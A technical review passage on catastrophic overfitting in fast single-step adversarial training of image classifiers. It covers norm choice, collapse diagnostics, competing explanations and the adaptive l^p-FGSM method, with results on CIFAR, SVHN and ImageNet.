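The possible jump is larger when the allowed perturbations can lie further apart. Zhong and colleagues compared common CIFAR-10 radii: 120 pixels under l0, 24 under l1, 8/255 under l-infinity and 0.5 under l2. The Euclidean distance between two allowed perturbations can then reach 26.8 under l0, 6.9 under l1, 3.5 under l-infinity and 1 under l2. This gives only an upper bound, but they also measured how much the loss varied when they moved the weights of trained networks slightly in two directions. It varied by tens under l0, even with a single altered pixel, by about 1 under l1,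 and by a few tenths at most under l2 and l-infinity.

### Smoothing the l0 loss

Zhong and colleagues keep the single-step attack and smooth the loss in two ways. One is to use soft labels, which replace the single correct class with a set of probabilities taken from the network's own earlier predictions. This lowers the bound on how fast the loss can change with the weights. The bound is the sum of the label's probabilities for the classes whose predicted probability has risen. Since the predicted probabilities can't all rise at once, a label spread over all the classes never reaches the maximum that a single-class label can.

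The other change is a trade-off loss, which combines the loss on the unaltered image with a term for the attacked image. The loss on the unaltered image has no jumps because it does not depend on an attack, so giving it more weight shrinks the jumps in the total loss.

The trade-off loss alone raised robust accuracy from 0.0% to 31.0% in single-step training and from 36.2% to 61.7% in twenty-step training. Most of its benefit therefore applies to multi-step training too, because l0 training is difficult even with a good attack, and a smoother loss helps in both cases. With both soft labels and the trade-off loss, single-step training no longer collapsed, and its gap to multi-step training narrowed significantly.

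If smoothing the loss prevents the l0 collapse without changing how the attack selects pixels, then poor pixel choices cannot be the whole cause. But the smoother network may have gradients that lead the single step to better pixels, in which case the two explanations, poor pixel choices and a loss that isn't smooth, overlap.

### Choosing p for a new dataset

The first decision is which attacks the network must withstand, because they determine the norm and radius of every test. The training step can use a different geometry from the tests, as Fast-EG-l1 does for l1 threats. For an l1 or l0 threat, the evidence favours a method designed for that norm over the steepest single step.

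For an l-infinity threat at 8/255, p = 16 is a reasonable first guess on CIFAR-10, but it failed on CIFAR-100. A sweep over p = 4, 8, 16, 32 and infinity will usually bracket the highest stable p. Each run should be as long as the final training, since a shorter run can end before a late collapse. The comparison should use the final weights and l-infinity PGD on held-out images. A value somewhat below the highest stable p is safer than the one with the best single result, because a run that was stable with one random seed may collapse with another. If a low p gives weak robustness, it should be tried again at a larger radius before being ruled out, since the short step may be the cause.

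Sweeping over p can use up the compute that single-step training saves. Five full single-step runs already take more compute than one run with seven-step PGD. A sweep makes sense when many later runs will use the chosen p with the same dataset, network, radius and schedule. For a single network, multi-step training may take less compute as well as being safer.

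## Diagnosing a collapse and testing its explanations

A collapse can take as few as 75 batches, a fifth of an epoch on CIFAR-10. A log with one entry per epoch therefore shows that a collapse happened but not what changed first. The order matters because each explanation of catastrophic overfitting has a different quantity as the cause, and many of these quantities change at about the same time as robust accuracy.

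### What to log and how often

The main measure is accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images. Evaluating 1,000 images takes about 10,000 gradients, a tenth of what an epoch of FGSM training takes, so it can be done every epoch. In 600 epochs of healthy training, Pan never saw this accuracy fall more than 6.5 points below its previous best. In the first abnormal epoch of every collapse, it was at least 9.6 points below. Eight points below the previous best is therefore a reasonable alarm threshold, although Pan's training method included extra penalties, and plain FGSM training may fluctuate more.

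The cosine between the training perturbation and the PGD perturbation gives an earlier warning, but in Pan's FGSM runs it fell from 0.79 to 0.32 in only 200 to 300 batches, less than one epoch of 383. Measuring the cosine every 50 batches on a fixed set of 128 images adds about 10% to the number of gradients computed. The attack should use the same random seed each time, so that only changes in the network affect the result.

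Pan also looked for earlier signs in the fluctuations of this cosine. Over the last 3,000 batches before the collapse, its variance rose by a factor of 150 to 280, and the correlation between successive measurements rose from about 0.7 to 0.88. Systems close to a tipping point often behave this way. But if the 3,000 batches include the final decline, that decline alone would raise the variance. In a public benchmark, similar statistics computed once per epoch gave a warning in only 3 of 11 collapses.

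PR1, the entropy gap and the gradient's length can be computed without extra gradients, so a training loop can log them every 50 batches. Medians and quartiles over the batch are more informative than a mean, which a few unusual images can dominate. The gradient's length is worth including because Mehouachi and Jabari saw it rise when their l-infinity training collapsed, but not in their stable l2 run.

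In *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, Lin, Yu and Liu describe another measure, the share of images for which the attack lowers the loss instead of raising it. Some images behave this way on networks trained with single-step attacks. FGSM training already computes the loss before and after the attack, so logging this share takes little extra compute.

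Logging can alter a training run, because the attacks it adds use random numbers that training would otherwise have used. Pan found that adding measurements changed which seeds collapsed. A separate random number generator for the measurements should prevent this.

### Measurements that miss a collapse

Short attacks can miss a collapse. In Pan's runs, three-step PGD gave a misleading accuracy of 86%. Even ten steps are not always enough. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added class patterns to ImageNet-100 and trained with FGSM, the networks appeared robust to PGD after the collapse, and only AutoAttack showed that they were not.

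One of Pan's collapsed networks had 43.2% accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images but only 7.5% under AutoAttack. The cosine between its FGSM and PGD perturbations was 0.055, low enough to reveal the collapse. Another collapsed network passed both the ten-step PGD check, with 59.2% accuracy, and the cosine check, with a value of 0.854, but its accuracy under 50-step PGD on test images was 25.6%.

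Pan concludes that this second network had memorized the validation distribution. But the comparison changes both the images and the number of attack steps, so the longer attack could also explain the difference. The network classified 92.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with about 80% for healthy networks in the same study. A sudden jump in clean accuracy is a reason to run a stronger attack. A gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy is a less useful warning sign, since Pan found gaps of 15 points in healthy runs.

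### The concentration hypothesis

Mehouachi and Jabari propose that a collapse begins when a few coordinates come to dominate the input gradient. FGSM still moves every coordinate by the full radius, which gives the remaining coordinates far more weight than they have in the gradient. The perturbation becomes less aligned with the gradient, and multi-step attacks can exploit the difference.

The evidence comes from a WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10. At the onset of the collapse, PR1 fell sharply and the angle between the gradient and its sign vector widened. PR1 determines this angle when the number of non-zero coordinates is fixed, so the two observations are not independent. In a supplementary analysis, which the paper calls preliminary, PR1 and the entropy gap rose moderately, then dropped, then partly recovered.

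A fall in PR1 at the onset does not establish that concentration causes the collapse. Once FGSM stops lowering accuracy, the network is effectively training on ordinary images, which could also change its gradients. Measuring PR1 and the FGSM–PGD cosine every 50 batches would show which falls first. If the cosine started to fall before PR1 did, concentration could not have started the decline.

Successful training might also concentrate the gradient. Under Lyu and colleagues' approximation, l-infinity training penalizes the gradient's l1 norm, and l1 penalties tend to push many coordinates towards zero. Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021) note in *ZeroGrad* that adversarially robust networks tend to have sparser input gradients. A comparison therefore needs a PGD run with the same network and schedule. If PR1 falls just as far in that run and training does not collapse, a low PR1 is not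 enough to cause a collapse.

The experiments with lower p do not settle whether collapse happens because the perturbation points too far from the gradient, since lowering p at a fixed radius also shortened the step. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's random-start perturbations are evidence against a simple version of this hypothesis. Training with some of them was more stable than training with FGSM perturbations of the same length, even though they pointed further from the gradient.

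Mehouachi and Jabari's adaptive method, which lowers p when the gradient is concentrated, also collapsed late in training on CIFAR-100. This does not refute the hypothesis, because the setting they used there aimed to reduce the angle by only 4%. They recommend a stronger setting for that dataset.

A more direct test would keep the FGSM step and add a penalty that prevents PR1 from falling. If the network still collapsed while PR1 stayed high, concentration would not be necessary for a collapse. Such a penalty requires differentiating the input gradient with respect to the weights. GradAlign also requires this, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that GradAlign made FGSM training about three times slower.

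### Why PR1 and the entropy gap can fall together

Mehouachi and Jabari saw PR1 and the entropy gap fall together at the collapse, although the gap also shrinks when the coordinates become more even. The table compares four gradients with 3,072 coordinates each.

| Gradient | PR1 | Entropy gap |
|---|---|---|
| All coordinates equal | 3,072 | 0 |
| Normally distributed, standard deviation 1 | 1,956 | 0.69 |
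| Ten coordinates of size 30, the others normally distributed | 624 | 1.05 |
| Ten coordinates of size 30, the others of size 1 | 937 | 0.29 |

Adding ten large coordinates to a normally distributed gradient lowers PR1 but raises the gap. For both to fall, the other coordinates must also become more similar in size, as in the last row. The reported fall in both is therefore possible, but it suggests a few large coordinates among others of similar size, not a growing number of coordinates near zero.

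Other explanations are possible. The plots show averages over the test set, so PR1 might have fallen mainly for some images and the gap mainly for others. The small constant that l^p-FGSM adds to each coordinate could also have reduced the gap if the measurements included it.

Logging the two parts of the gap, H_m and H, separately would help. H_m is high when some coordinates have extremely small shares, and H is low when a few coordinates have most of the total. A fall in H_m would mean that the smallest shares had grown. A fall in the fraction of coordinates below, say, 1% of the root mean square would show this more directly.

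### When noise raises PR1

Single-step methods often add noise, and Mehouachi and Jabari prove a lemma about its effect on concentration. Suppose each gradient coordinate receives independent uniform noise between −M and M. If a coordinate's absolute value is at least M, the noise leaves its expected absolute value unchanged. If the absolute value is smaller, the noise can flip the coordinate's sign, and the expected absolute value rises by

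(M − |g_i|)² / (2M)

The noise also raises the expected squared length of the gradient by dM²/3, whatever the sizes of the coordinates. PR1 rises only if the l1 norm grows enough to outweigh the growth in length. The lemma expresses this condition with two quantities:

κ = (1/(dM²)) Σ max(M − |g_i|, 0)²

ν = M‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂²

κ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the gradient the noise overpowers. ν compares the noise with the typical size of the coordinates that make up most of the l1 norm. If κ > ν/3, the probability that PR1 does not fall is at least

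1 − exp( −d(κ − ν/3)² / (8(sin θ_∞ + ν)²) )

where θ_∞ is the angle between the gradient and its sign vector before the noise. The exponent grows with d, so in high dimensions the result is almost certain unless κ is very close to ν/3.

The expected norms of the example gradient (8, −2, 1, 1) show how the condition works, although the gradient has too few coordinates for a useful probability. With M = 3, κ is 0.25 and ν/3 is 0.17, so the condition holds. The expected l1 norm rises from 12 to 13.5 and the expected squared length from 70 to 82, so PR1 rises from about 2.06 to 2.22. With M = 0.5, the noise cannot flip any sign, so κ is zero and the expected PR1 falls slightly.

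However, the higher PR1 measures how well the noisy gradient aligns with its own signs, not how well those signs align with the original gradient. In the earlier example, one coordinate has size 1 and the other 3,071 are practically zero. Noise with M = 0.01 raises PR1 from about 1 to 243, so the cosine between the noisy gradient and its signs rises from 0.018 to 0.28. The cosine between those signs and the original gradient stays at about 0.018, because the step still changes every coordinate by the same amount.

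Adding noise to the input image leaves PR1 unchanged in logistic regression, because the input gradient has the same direction everywhere. In a ReLU network, the noise changes the gradient through the softmax and by switching units on or off. Switching one unit can change many of the gradient's coordinates together, so the changes need not be independent, uniform or large enough to outweigh the small coordinates. The lemma therefore does not explain why random starts help.

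### Small coordinates that change sign

Golgooni and colleagues focus on the gradient coordinates closest to zero, whose FGSM entries jump when a weight update changes their sign.

A small change in the gradient can change the FGSM perturbation much more than the l2 perturbation. Suppose a weight update adds normally distributed noise to a normally distributed gradient, and the noise is 10% as long as the gradient. About 3% of the coordinates change sign, which changes the FGSM perturbation by 36% of its length. The l2 perturbation changes by 10%. If the noise is 1% as long, the changes are 11% and 1%.

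Golgooni and colleagues argue that these jumps lead to sudden, large weight updates. At a minimum of the FGSM loss, the total derivative with respect to the weights should be zero. One term in this derivative, which measures how the perturbation changes with the weights, becomes infinite when a gradient coordinate is exactly zero. They infer that the rest of the derivative, which drives the weight update, must become very large to cancel it.

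This reasoning is only heuristic. The optimizer treats the perturbation as fixed and never computes the infinite term, and the weight gradient of a network with finite weights remains finite. The argument also requires a coordinate whose gradient is zero at the original image but not at the attacked one, so it depends on a nonlinear loss.

In one experiment, a PreAct ResNet-18 trained with a random start and a step size of 2ε collapsed on CIFAR-10. During the epoch of the collapse, the weights changed much more than in other epochs, and so did the perturbations for a fixed batch. Setting the smallest 35% of gradient coordinates to zero removed the jump in the perturbations. But zeroing them also changed the training run, so the jump may have disappeared because the network did not collapse.

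The perturbation's length could also explain part of the result. Coordinates with a zeroed gradient keep their random starting values, which makes the perturbation about 12% shorter. It is then as long as an FGSM step of 7/255, which is close to the length that Wong and colleagues' random start gives. For a normally distributed gradient, the smallest 35% of coordinates provide only about 10% of the predicted gain, so the attack loses little strength. A useful control would zero the gradient in a random 35% of coordinates instead. If that prevented the collapse equally well, the coordinates with small gradients would not be responsible.

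Golgooni and colleagues doubt that every small gradient coordinate is harmful. Their second method, MultiGrad, computes gradients from several random starting points and perturbs only the coordinates whose signs agree. This targets unstable signs directly but requires more gradients.

### Growth of the mixed Hessian

*A Training-Dynamics View of Catastrophic Overfitting*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, attributes the collapse to rapid growth of the mixed Hessian. This is the matrix of second derivatives taken once with respect to an input coordinate and once with respect to a weight. If B is this matrix and Δθ is a small weight update, the input gradient changes by approximately

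Δg ≈ BΔθ

The mixed Hessian therefore measures how quickly the attack direction can change during training. The ordinary Hessian H measures how quickly the gradient changes as the image changes, with the weights held fixed. A loss can be linear in the input and still have a large mixed Hessian.

The mixed Hessian B also appears in Golgooni and colleagues' derivation, so the two explanations are compatible. Small coordinates in the input gradient make the perturbation sensitive to changes in that gradient. If B grows, the same weight update changes the gradient more and flips more of its signs.

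The study prevents the collapse with a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty also improves the robustness of multi-step training. It may therefore have benefits unrelated to catastrophic overfitting, so its success is weaker evidence for this cause.

### Non-linearity from a single filter

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trace the failure to a loss that stops being linear within the ball. In their experiments, a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, trained at radius 10/255, collapsed in the same way as a ResNet, so the failure does not require a deep network.

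After the collapse, one filter resembled a Laplace filter, an edge detector that strongly amplifies fine-grained noise. On an unaltered image, most of its outputs were negative, so the ReLU units after it were off. A little random noise switched nearly half of them on, which changed the input gradient almost completely. The filter and its outgoing weights also grew much larger than the others.

Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse. This is strong evidence that the filter caused the non-linearity in that network. The result does not explain why training produced the filter, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find particular filters responsible for the non-linearity in deep networks.

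Their GradAlign penalty provides further evidence, because keeping gradients aligned prevented the collapse in their own runs. But when Zhao and colleagues tested GradAlign on CIFAR-10 at radius 16/255, all three runs collapsed. One would have to log gradient alignment in such runs to tell whether the penalty was too weak or training failed despite good alignment.

### Features that push the network towards curvature

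Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argue that the network becomes more non-linear because it has to learn to combine easy features with harder, more robust ones. If this non-linearity makes FGSM fail, the network can go back to using only the easy features.

One test of this explanation used CIFAR-10 images with a different pattern added for each class. Before the collapse, the network used both the patterns and the original image content. Afterward, accuracy fell on images without the patterns and on images with another class's pattern, so the network was relying mainly on the patterns.

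They also measured curvature as the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, averaged over 100 training images. It rose steeply at first under both FGSM and PGD training. It then levelled off under PGD, but under FGSM it grew to about 100 times the PGD value. Curvature on unmodified CIFAR-10 went through the same two stages. Because the first rise also occurs in training that doesn't collapse, rising curvature alone is a poor sign of collapse.

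In another experiment, they removed any component of the original images that overlapped with the added patterns, so the network no longer had to combine the two kinds of feature to become robust. Curvature stayed low, and training did not collapse at any tested combination of pattern strength and radius. This is evidence that interaction between the features helps cause the collapse, at least with artificial patterns.

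The evidence for natural images is less direct. Removing high frequencies from CIFAR-10 images prevented the collapse at radius 8/255, raising robust accuracy from 0.0% to 47.0%, but the network still collapsed at 16/255. High-frequency features can therefore contribute to the collapse, but they are not its only cause.

### Weight drift

Pan examined how the weights move during a collapse. In one FGSM run, he compared two checkpoints 100 batches apart. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%.

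Pan also kept an exponential moving average of the weights, which gives recent weights the most influence. He then recomputed the FGSM attack at each point along a straight line from this average to the current weights. Along every path, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level. After the collapse, robust accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value along the path. Pan concludes that the training loss does almost nothing to bring the weights back.

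The loss may be less flat than it looks from the percentage. Pan trained with label smoothing of 0.4, which spreads part of each label over the other classes. With ten classes, this keeps the loss above about 1.4 even for perfect predictions. If the loss were 1.9, for example, a change of 7.5% would be about 30% of the loss that training could still remove.

The weight average kept 44% to 46% robust accuracy throughout the event. This is expected over 100 batches, because the new weights contribute only about 5% of the average. The longer benchmark runs are more informative. In 7 of 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs, the average never collapsed during 100 epochs of training, and in the other four it collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later.

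The lack of a force pulling the weights back can explain why a collapse persists, but not why it starts. Pan treats the drift as random, yet he finds that plain FGSM training has a persistent bias that eventually shifts the average too. Something must cause that bias, possibly curvature or unstable perturbations. Weight drift therefore complements the other explanations more than it competes with them.

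It is still unclear where in the network the damage occurs. *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that early layers changed first and most. Pan found that eight convolutions in the last two stages accounted for 58% of the squared weight change. But those stages contain more than 90% of a ResNet-18's weights, so early layers could still have changed more per weight. Restoring the parts that changed most recovered only a small share of the lost robustness, which suggests that the damage was spread across the network.

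### The backdoor account

In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to training images so that the network learns to associate it with a class. Zhao and colleagues propose that FGSM perturbations can act as weak triggers, which the network learns to recognize and use to identify the correct class. This develops an idea from *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, which uses the term "self-fitting" for when a network learns the information contained in the perturbation.

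Zhao and colleagues tested the idea by adding a penalty on the part of the perturbation that images of the same class share. The penalty prevented the collapse for two training methods, two architectures and both CIFAR datasets. As written, however, it applies to the sign of the gradient, and the sign function's derivative is zero almost everywhere. Such a penalty could not change the weights, so its effect must depend on how the code handles the sign function.

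Other measurements fit the account less well. If perturbations contained strong class triggers, those from different classes should be easy to separate. Zhao and colleagues found clear separation before the collapse but almost complete overlap afterwards. They also found that FGSM perturbations within a class were less similar to each other than PGD perturbations were. They answer that the trigger is only a small part of the perturbation, which is possible but makes the account harder to test.

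They also found unusually large weights in collapsed networks. Penalizing these outliers kept all three runs stable at radius 16/255, while an ordinary l2 weight penalty did not. These outliers may be a deep-network counterpart of the single large filter that Andriushchenko and Flammarion found. Fine-tuning on unaltered images also repaired collapsed networks, but the collapse tended to return when FGSM training resumed.

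Zhao and colleagues attribute the collapse to the restricted directions that a single-step attack can take. Replacing FGSM with an l2 step might not help, because that step also comes from one gradient. It also preserves the relative sizes of the gradient's coordinates, which could carry more information about the class than the signs FGSM uses.

### What the explanations predict about the norm

The norm could matter under each of these explanations, but for different reasons. The table shows what we would expect under each if the perturbations had equal length.

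| Explanation | Expected effect of lowering p towards 2 |
|---|---|
| Gradient concentration | More stable training, especially when PR1 is low |
| Small coordinates | More stable training, because sign changes alter the perturbation less |
| Mixed Hessian | More stable training if sensitivity to changes in the gradient is the problem |
| Local non-linearity | Depends on how strongly the loss curves along the new direction |
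| Interacting features | Depends on which features survive the new perturbation |
| Weight drift | No clear prediction without a cause for the drift |
| Backdoor triggers | Little benefit unless the new perturbation contains less class information |

One could compare several of these predictions by resuming a single run from weights saved about 500 batches before a collapse. Training would continue separately with FGSM, with FGSM after zeroing the smallest coordinates, and with an l2 step, all scaled to the same length for each image. Each continuation should use the same order of images and several random seeds. Logging PR1, gradient alignment and the FGSM–PGD cosine every 50 batches would show which quantity changes first, and whether changing the direction alone can prevent the collapse.

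## Choosing the norm for each image from its gradient

With a fixed p, every image gets the same norm, however concentrated its gradient is. Mehouachi and Jabari propose adaptive l^p-FGSM, a training method that computes a new p for each image at every training step. If FGSM is dangerous because of concentrated gradients, p has to fall only for images that have them, and the rest can keep a stronger l-infinity attack.

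### The algorithm

The user sets one number, β, which is the fraction by which the algorithm tries to reduce the angle between the FGSM perturbation and the gradient. At β = 0 the method is plain FGSM. For each batch, the training loop goes through these steps:

1. Compute the input gradient g of each image.
2. Compute PR1 and the entropy gap H_m − H from the sizes of the gradient's coordinates, after adding the small stabilizing constant to each size.
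3. Compute the angle θ between the FGSM perturbation and the gradient from cos θ = √(PR1/d).
4. Set the target cosine, τ = cos((1 − β)θ).
5. Solve the first-order approximation of the cosine for q:

q = 1 + (τ · √(d/PR1) − 1) / (H_m − H)

6. Convert q to p = q/(q − 1).
7. Take the single l^p step of radius ε from the original image.
8. Update the network's weights on the altered images.

Mehouachi and Jabari derive the expression for q as a lower limit. Any larger q up to 2 would bring the perturbation closer to the gradient. Using the limit gives the largest p that meets the target, and therefore the strongest l-infinity attack that meets it. Steps 2 to 6 need only a few sums over a gradient that FGSM computes anyway, and they added about 2% to the training time.

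The rule for p does not include the radius ε. An image with a given gradient gets the same p at 8/255 and at 16/255, although the step at 16/255 is twice as long and a single long step is riskier. At a larger radius, p can fall only if the gradients change.

### A worked example

For the example gradient (8, −2, 1, 1), PR1 is 2.06 and the entropy gap is 0.809. The cosine of θ is 0.717, so θ is 44.2 degrees. With β = 0.1, the target angle is 90% of that, or 39.8 degrees, and τ is 0.7687. Then

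q = 1 + (0.7687/0.7171 − 1)/0.809 = 1.089

and p is 1.089/0.089, or about 12.2. At a radius of 1, the perturbation is (0.971, −0.859, 0.807, 0.807).

The exact cosine between this perturbation and the gradient is 0.7681, compared with the target of 0.7687. Solving the exact formula for the cosine would have given p = 12.1, so the approximation works well here. It becomes less accurate as β grows:

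| β | Target angle | p | Angle reached | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (FGSM) | 44.2° | ∞ | 44.2° | 2 |
| 0.01 | 43.7° | 109 | 43.7° | 1.97 |
| 0.04 | 42.4° | 28 | 42.4° | 1.88 |
| 0.1 | 39.8° | 12.2 | 39.8° | 1.73 |
| 0.5 | 22.1° | 3.8 | 25.6° | 1.26 |
| 1 | 0° | 3.1 | 19.3° | 1.16 |

At β = 1 the perturbation should lie along the gradient, which requires p = 2, but the first-order formula stops at 3.1.

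β also shortens the step (last column). With only four coordinates, β = 0.1 reduces the angle by 10% and the length by 14%, so the two effects are similar in size. On real images, β mostly sets the length, even though it is defined as a change of angle. For a normally distributed CIFAR-10 gradient, β = 0.1 gives a p of about 16, which reduces the angle from 37 to about 34 degrees and the length by 41%. The step is 20% shorter than FGSM's with β = 0.04 and 6% shorter with β = 0.01.

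### How p responds to the shape of the gradient

When the coordinates of a gradient differ only slightly in size, the l^p step keeps a fraction q − 1 of those differences and evens out the rest. The angle to the gradient then shrinks by the same fraction, so q − 1 is close to β. This gives a rule of thumb:

p ≈ 1 + 1/β

The table compares it with the algorithm's values for several gradients. Every gradient except the example has 3,072 coordinates. In the fourth row, the logarithms of the coordinates' sizes follow a normal distribution with variance 1.

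| Gradient | PR1/d | Entropy gap | p at β = 0.01 | p at β = 0.04 | p at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal sizes | 1.00 | 0.00 | 102 | 27 | 11.5 |
| Normally distributed | 0.64 | 0.69 | 143 | 37 | 15.8 |
| Example, (8, −2, 1, 1) | 0.51 | 0.81 | 109 | 28 | 12.2 |
| Log-normal sizes | 0.37 | 1.00 | 84 | 22 | 9.6 |
| Ten coordinates of size 30, the others of size 1 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 21 | 6.0 | 3.0 |

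Mehouachi and Jabari say the rule gives a high p to evenly spread gradients and a low p to concentrated ones. The first four rows follow this pattern only loosely. As PR1/d falls from 1 to 0.37, p changes by less than a factor of two, and the most even gradient gets a lower p than the normally distributed one.

The last gradient is barely more concentrated than the log-normal one by PR1, yet its p is less than a third as large. The difference comes from the entropy gap, which divides the whole expression. Mehouachi and Jabari saw a low PR1 together with a small gap at the onset of a collapse, so the rule responds strongly to that kind of collapse. It responds much less if the gradient becomes concentrated because many coordinates shrink towards zero, which widens the gap.

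The weak response in the first four rows comes partly from the choice of target. Because τ depends on each image's own θ, the algorithm turns every perturbation by the same fraction, including those that are already well aligned. Mehouachi and Jabari first introduce τ differently, as a minimum for the cosine. With a fixed minimum of 0.8, the example gradient would get p = 8 and the normally distributed one p = 263. A fixed minimum separates concentrated gradients from even ones more sharply, but it must suit the dataset, whereas a relative target works at any typical angle.

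### Where the first-order formula breaks down

Changing the last coordinate of the example gradient from 1 to 0.01 makes the gradient more concentrated and widens θ to 48.5 degrees. A lower p would suit this gradient better, but at β = 0.1 the formula raises p from 12 to 24 because the tiny coordinate also widens the entropy gap. The step still comes close to the target angle, at 44.1 degrees instead of 43.6, because the perturbation's direction changes quickly as the entry for that coordinate shrinks. The larger entries stay almost as equal in size as under FGSM.

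An exact zero causes a bigger error. For (8, −2, 1, 0), the true FGSM angle is 40.1 degrees, but code that counts the zero in d computes 48.5 degrees. With a stabilizing constant of 10⁻¹², the entropy gap is 7.9 and p is 86. The resulting angle is 39.6 degrees, about 1% below the true FGSM angle instead of the 10% set by β.

The formula can also overshoot the target angle. Suppose one coordinate of a CIFAR-10 gradient has size 1 and the other 3,071 have size 0.001. The FGSM angle is 85.8 degrees and the target at β = 0.1 is 77.2 degrees. The formula gives q = 2.19, which means p = 1.84, and the perturbation is only 2.3 degrees from the gradient. An exact calculation gives p = 4.1. Code that uses the approximation should at least cap q at 2.

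When all coordinates have the same size, both the numerator and the entropy gap are zero. Their ratio has a well-defined limit, which gives p ≈ 1 + 1/β, but rounding errors can make the computed ratio almost anything. In this case, p affects the length of the perturbation but not its direction. At p = 11.5, the step for a CIFAR-10 image is half as long as FGSM's.

The code can avoid all these errors by solving the exact formula for the cosine, counting only the non-zero coordinates in d. The exact cosine never falls as q goes from 1 to 2, so repeatedly halving that interval always finds the target. Twenty halvings locate q to within a millionth, and each takes two sums over the gradient and no extra pass through the network. The only remaining special case is a gradient whose non-zero entries all have the same size, for which the code can use p = 1 + 1/β directly.

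### Results on CIFAR and SVHN

Mehouachi and Jabari compared the adaptive method with four other single-step methods at radii from 2/255 to 16/255. They trained WideResNet-28-10 on the two CIFAR datasets and PreAct ResNet-18 on SVHN for 30 epochs. These runs used stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate between 0.001 and 0.2 and a dropout rate of 0.1, whereas their sweeps over fixed p used Adam. They set β to 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and to 0.1 on CIFAR-100. For the other methods, they used the settings recommended in the original papers.

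The table gives accuracy under PGD-50-10 at the training radius, with accuracy on unaltered images in brackets.

| Dataset and radius | Adaptive l^p-FGSM | N-FGSM | GradAlign | ZeroGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 51.31% (81.67%) | 49.51% (81.64%) | 50.12% (82.16%) | 48.32% (84.16%) |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 37.16% (63.84%) | 25.11% (56.75%) | 26.24% (57.88%) | 14.66% (75.43%) |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 32.41% (53.46%) | 26.71% (56.42%) | 26.97% (58.55%) | 23.72% (60.78%) |
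| CIFAR-100, 16/255 | 18.41% (40.56%) | 14.29% (38.37%) | 14.23% (36.17%) | 4.92% (56.42%) |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 56.72% (91.06%) | 45.64% (89.59%) | 43.88% (90.16%) | 35.96% (92.43%) |
| SVHN, 12/255 | 36.88% (90.02%) | 26.17% (81.49%) | 23.64% (84.12%) | 14.16% (88.11%) |

The fourth competitor, FGSM with a random start, had a robust accuracy of 0.00% in all six settings.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the adaptive method leads GradAlign by 1.2 points of robust accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points across its own runs. At 16/255 the lead is about 11 points, and accuracy on unaltered images is also six to seven points higher than with GradAlign or N-FGSM. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, the adaptive method's robust accuracy is more than five points higher than that of either method, but its accuracy on unaltered images is three to five points lower.

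At small radii, the method had no consistent advantage. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it was the least robust of the five methods, though by less than 0.6 points, and had the lowest accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-100 at the same radius, it was the most robust, at 55.29% against 52.63% for ZeroGrad, but its accuracy on unaltered images was about five points lower.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Mehouachi and Jabari chose β separately for different datasets, while the other methods used published settings that may not suit a WideResNet trained on this schedule. When they later tested their method on a common benchmark with a different network, N-FGSM and GradAlign beat it by about a point under 50-step PGD on CIFAR-10.

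The CIFAR-10 results are also hard to reconcile with such a small β. For a normally distributed gradient, β = 0.01 turns the perturbation less than half a degree from the FGSM direction. The perturbation is as long as an FGSM step of 7.5/255 when the radius is 8/255, and about 15/255 when the radius is 16/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's FGSM runs were unreliable above 6/255. This β also corresponds to p = 143, which is far above the values at which fixed-p training collapsed on CIFAR-10.

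One possible explanation is that p falls sharply whenever a collapse begins and then recovers, as the last row of the gradient table would allow. Logging the distribution of p every 50 batches would show whether this happens. The dropout and the optimizer may also have made training more stable. A control run could give every image the median p from the adaptive run. If the control is equally stable and robust, choosing p for each image adds nothing.

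### Fine-tuning on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Mehouachi and Jabari started from a ResNet-50 already trained to classify unaltered images and trained it adversarially for 15 epochs, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001 and β = 0.1. They took the results for the other three methods from the paper that introduced N-FGSM, which also used pre-trained weights and 15 epochs of training. Accuracy on unaltered images is again in brackets.

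| Method | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive l^p-FGSM | 37.94% (53.18%) | 28.35% (48.42%) | 19.79% (48.61%) |
| N-FGSM | 38.07% (54.39%) | 26.28% (47.56%) | 17.12% (47.70%) |
| FGSM with random start | 36.86% (56.29%) | 25.12% (50.81%) | 16.49% (47.67%) |
| FGSM | 38.21% (54.72%) | 25.86% (48.50%) | 0.08% (48.55%) |

At 6/255, FGSM collapsed and the adaptive method was 2.7 points more robust than N-FGSM, with slightly higher accuracy on unaltered images. At 2/255, FGSM and N-FGSM were slightly more robust than the adaptive method. Since the baselines come from another group's code, differences of two or three points could be partly due to other details of training.

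Avoiding collapse at 6/255 is a larger effect, but the shorter step could explain it. If the gradient is normally distributed, β = 0.1 gives a step only 46% as long as FGSM's on images this large. At a radius of 6/255, that is as long as an FGSM step of about 2.8/255, and FGSM was still stable at 4/255. The experiments lack an FGSM control trained with a step of 2.8/255 and tested at 6/255. If that run stayed stable and reached about 20% robust accuracy, the direction of the l^p step would have made little difference.

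### Runs of 200 epochs

Mehouachi and Jabari also trained WideResNet-28-10 on the CIFAR datasets for 200 epochs, at radii of 8/255 and 16/255. They went back to Adam with a learning rate of 0.001. Training did not collapse, but robust accuracy declined slightly over time, which they identify as robust overfitting. They recommend early stopping and cyclical learning rates to counter it.

These runs are better evidence of stability than the 30-epoch comparison, because plain FGSM becomes less stable as training gets longer. But their experiments with a different network and schedule showed that stability under one optimizer does not guarantee stability under another.

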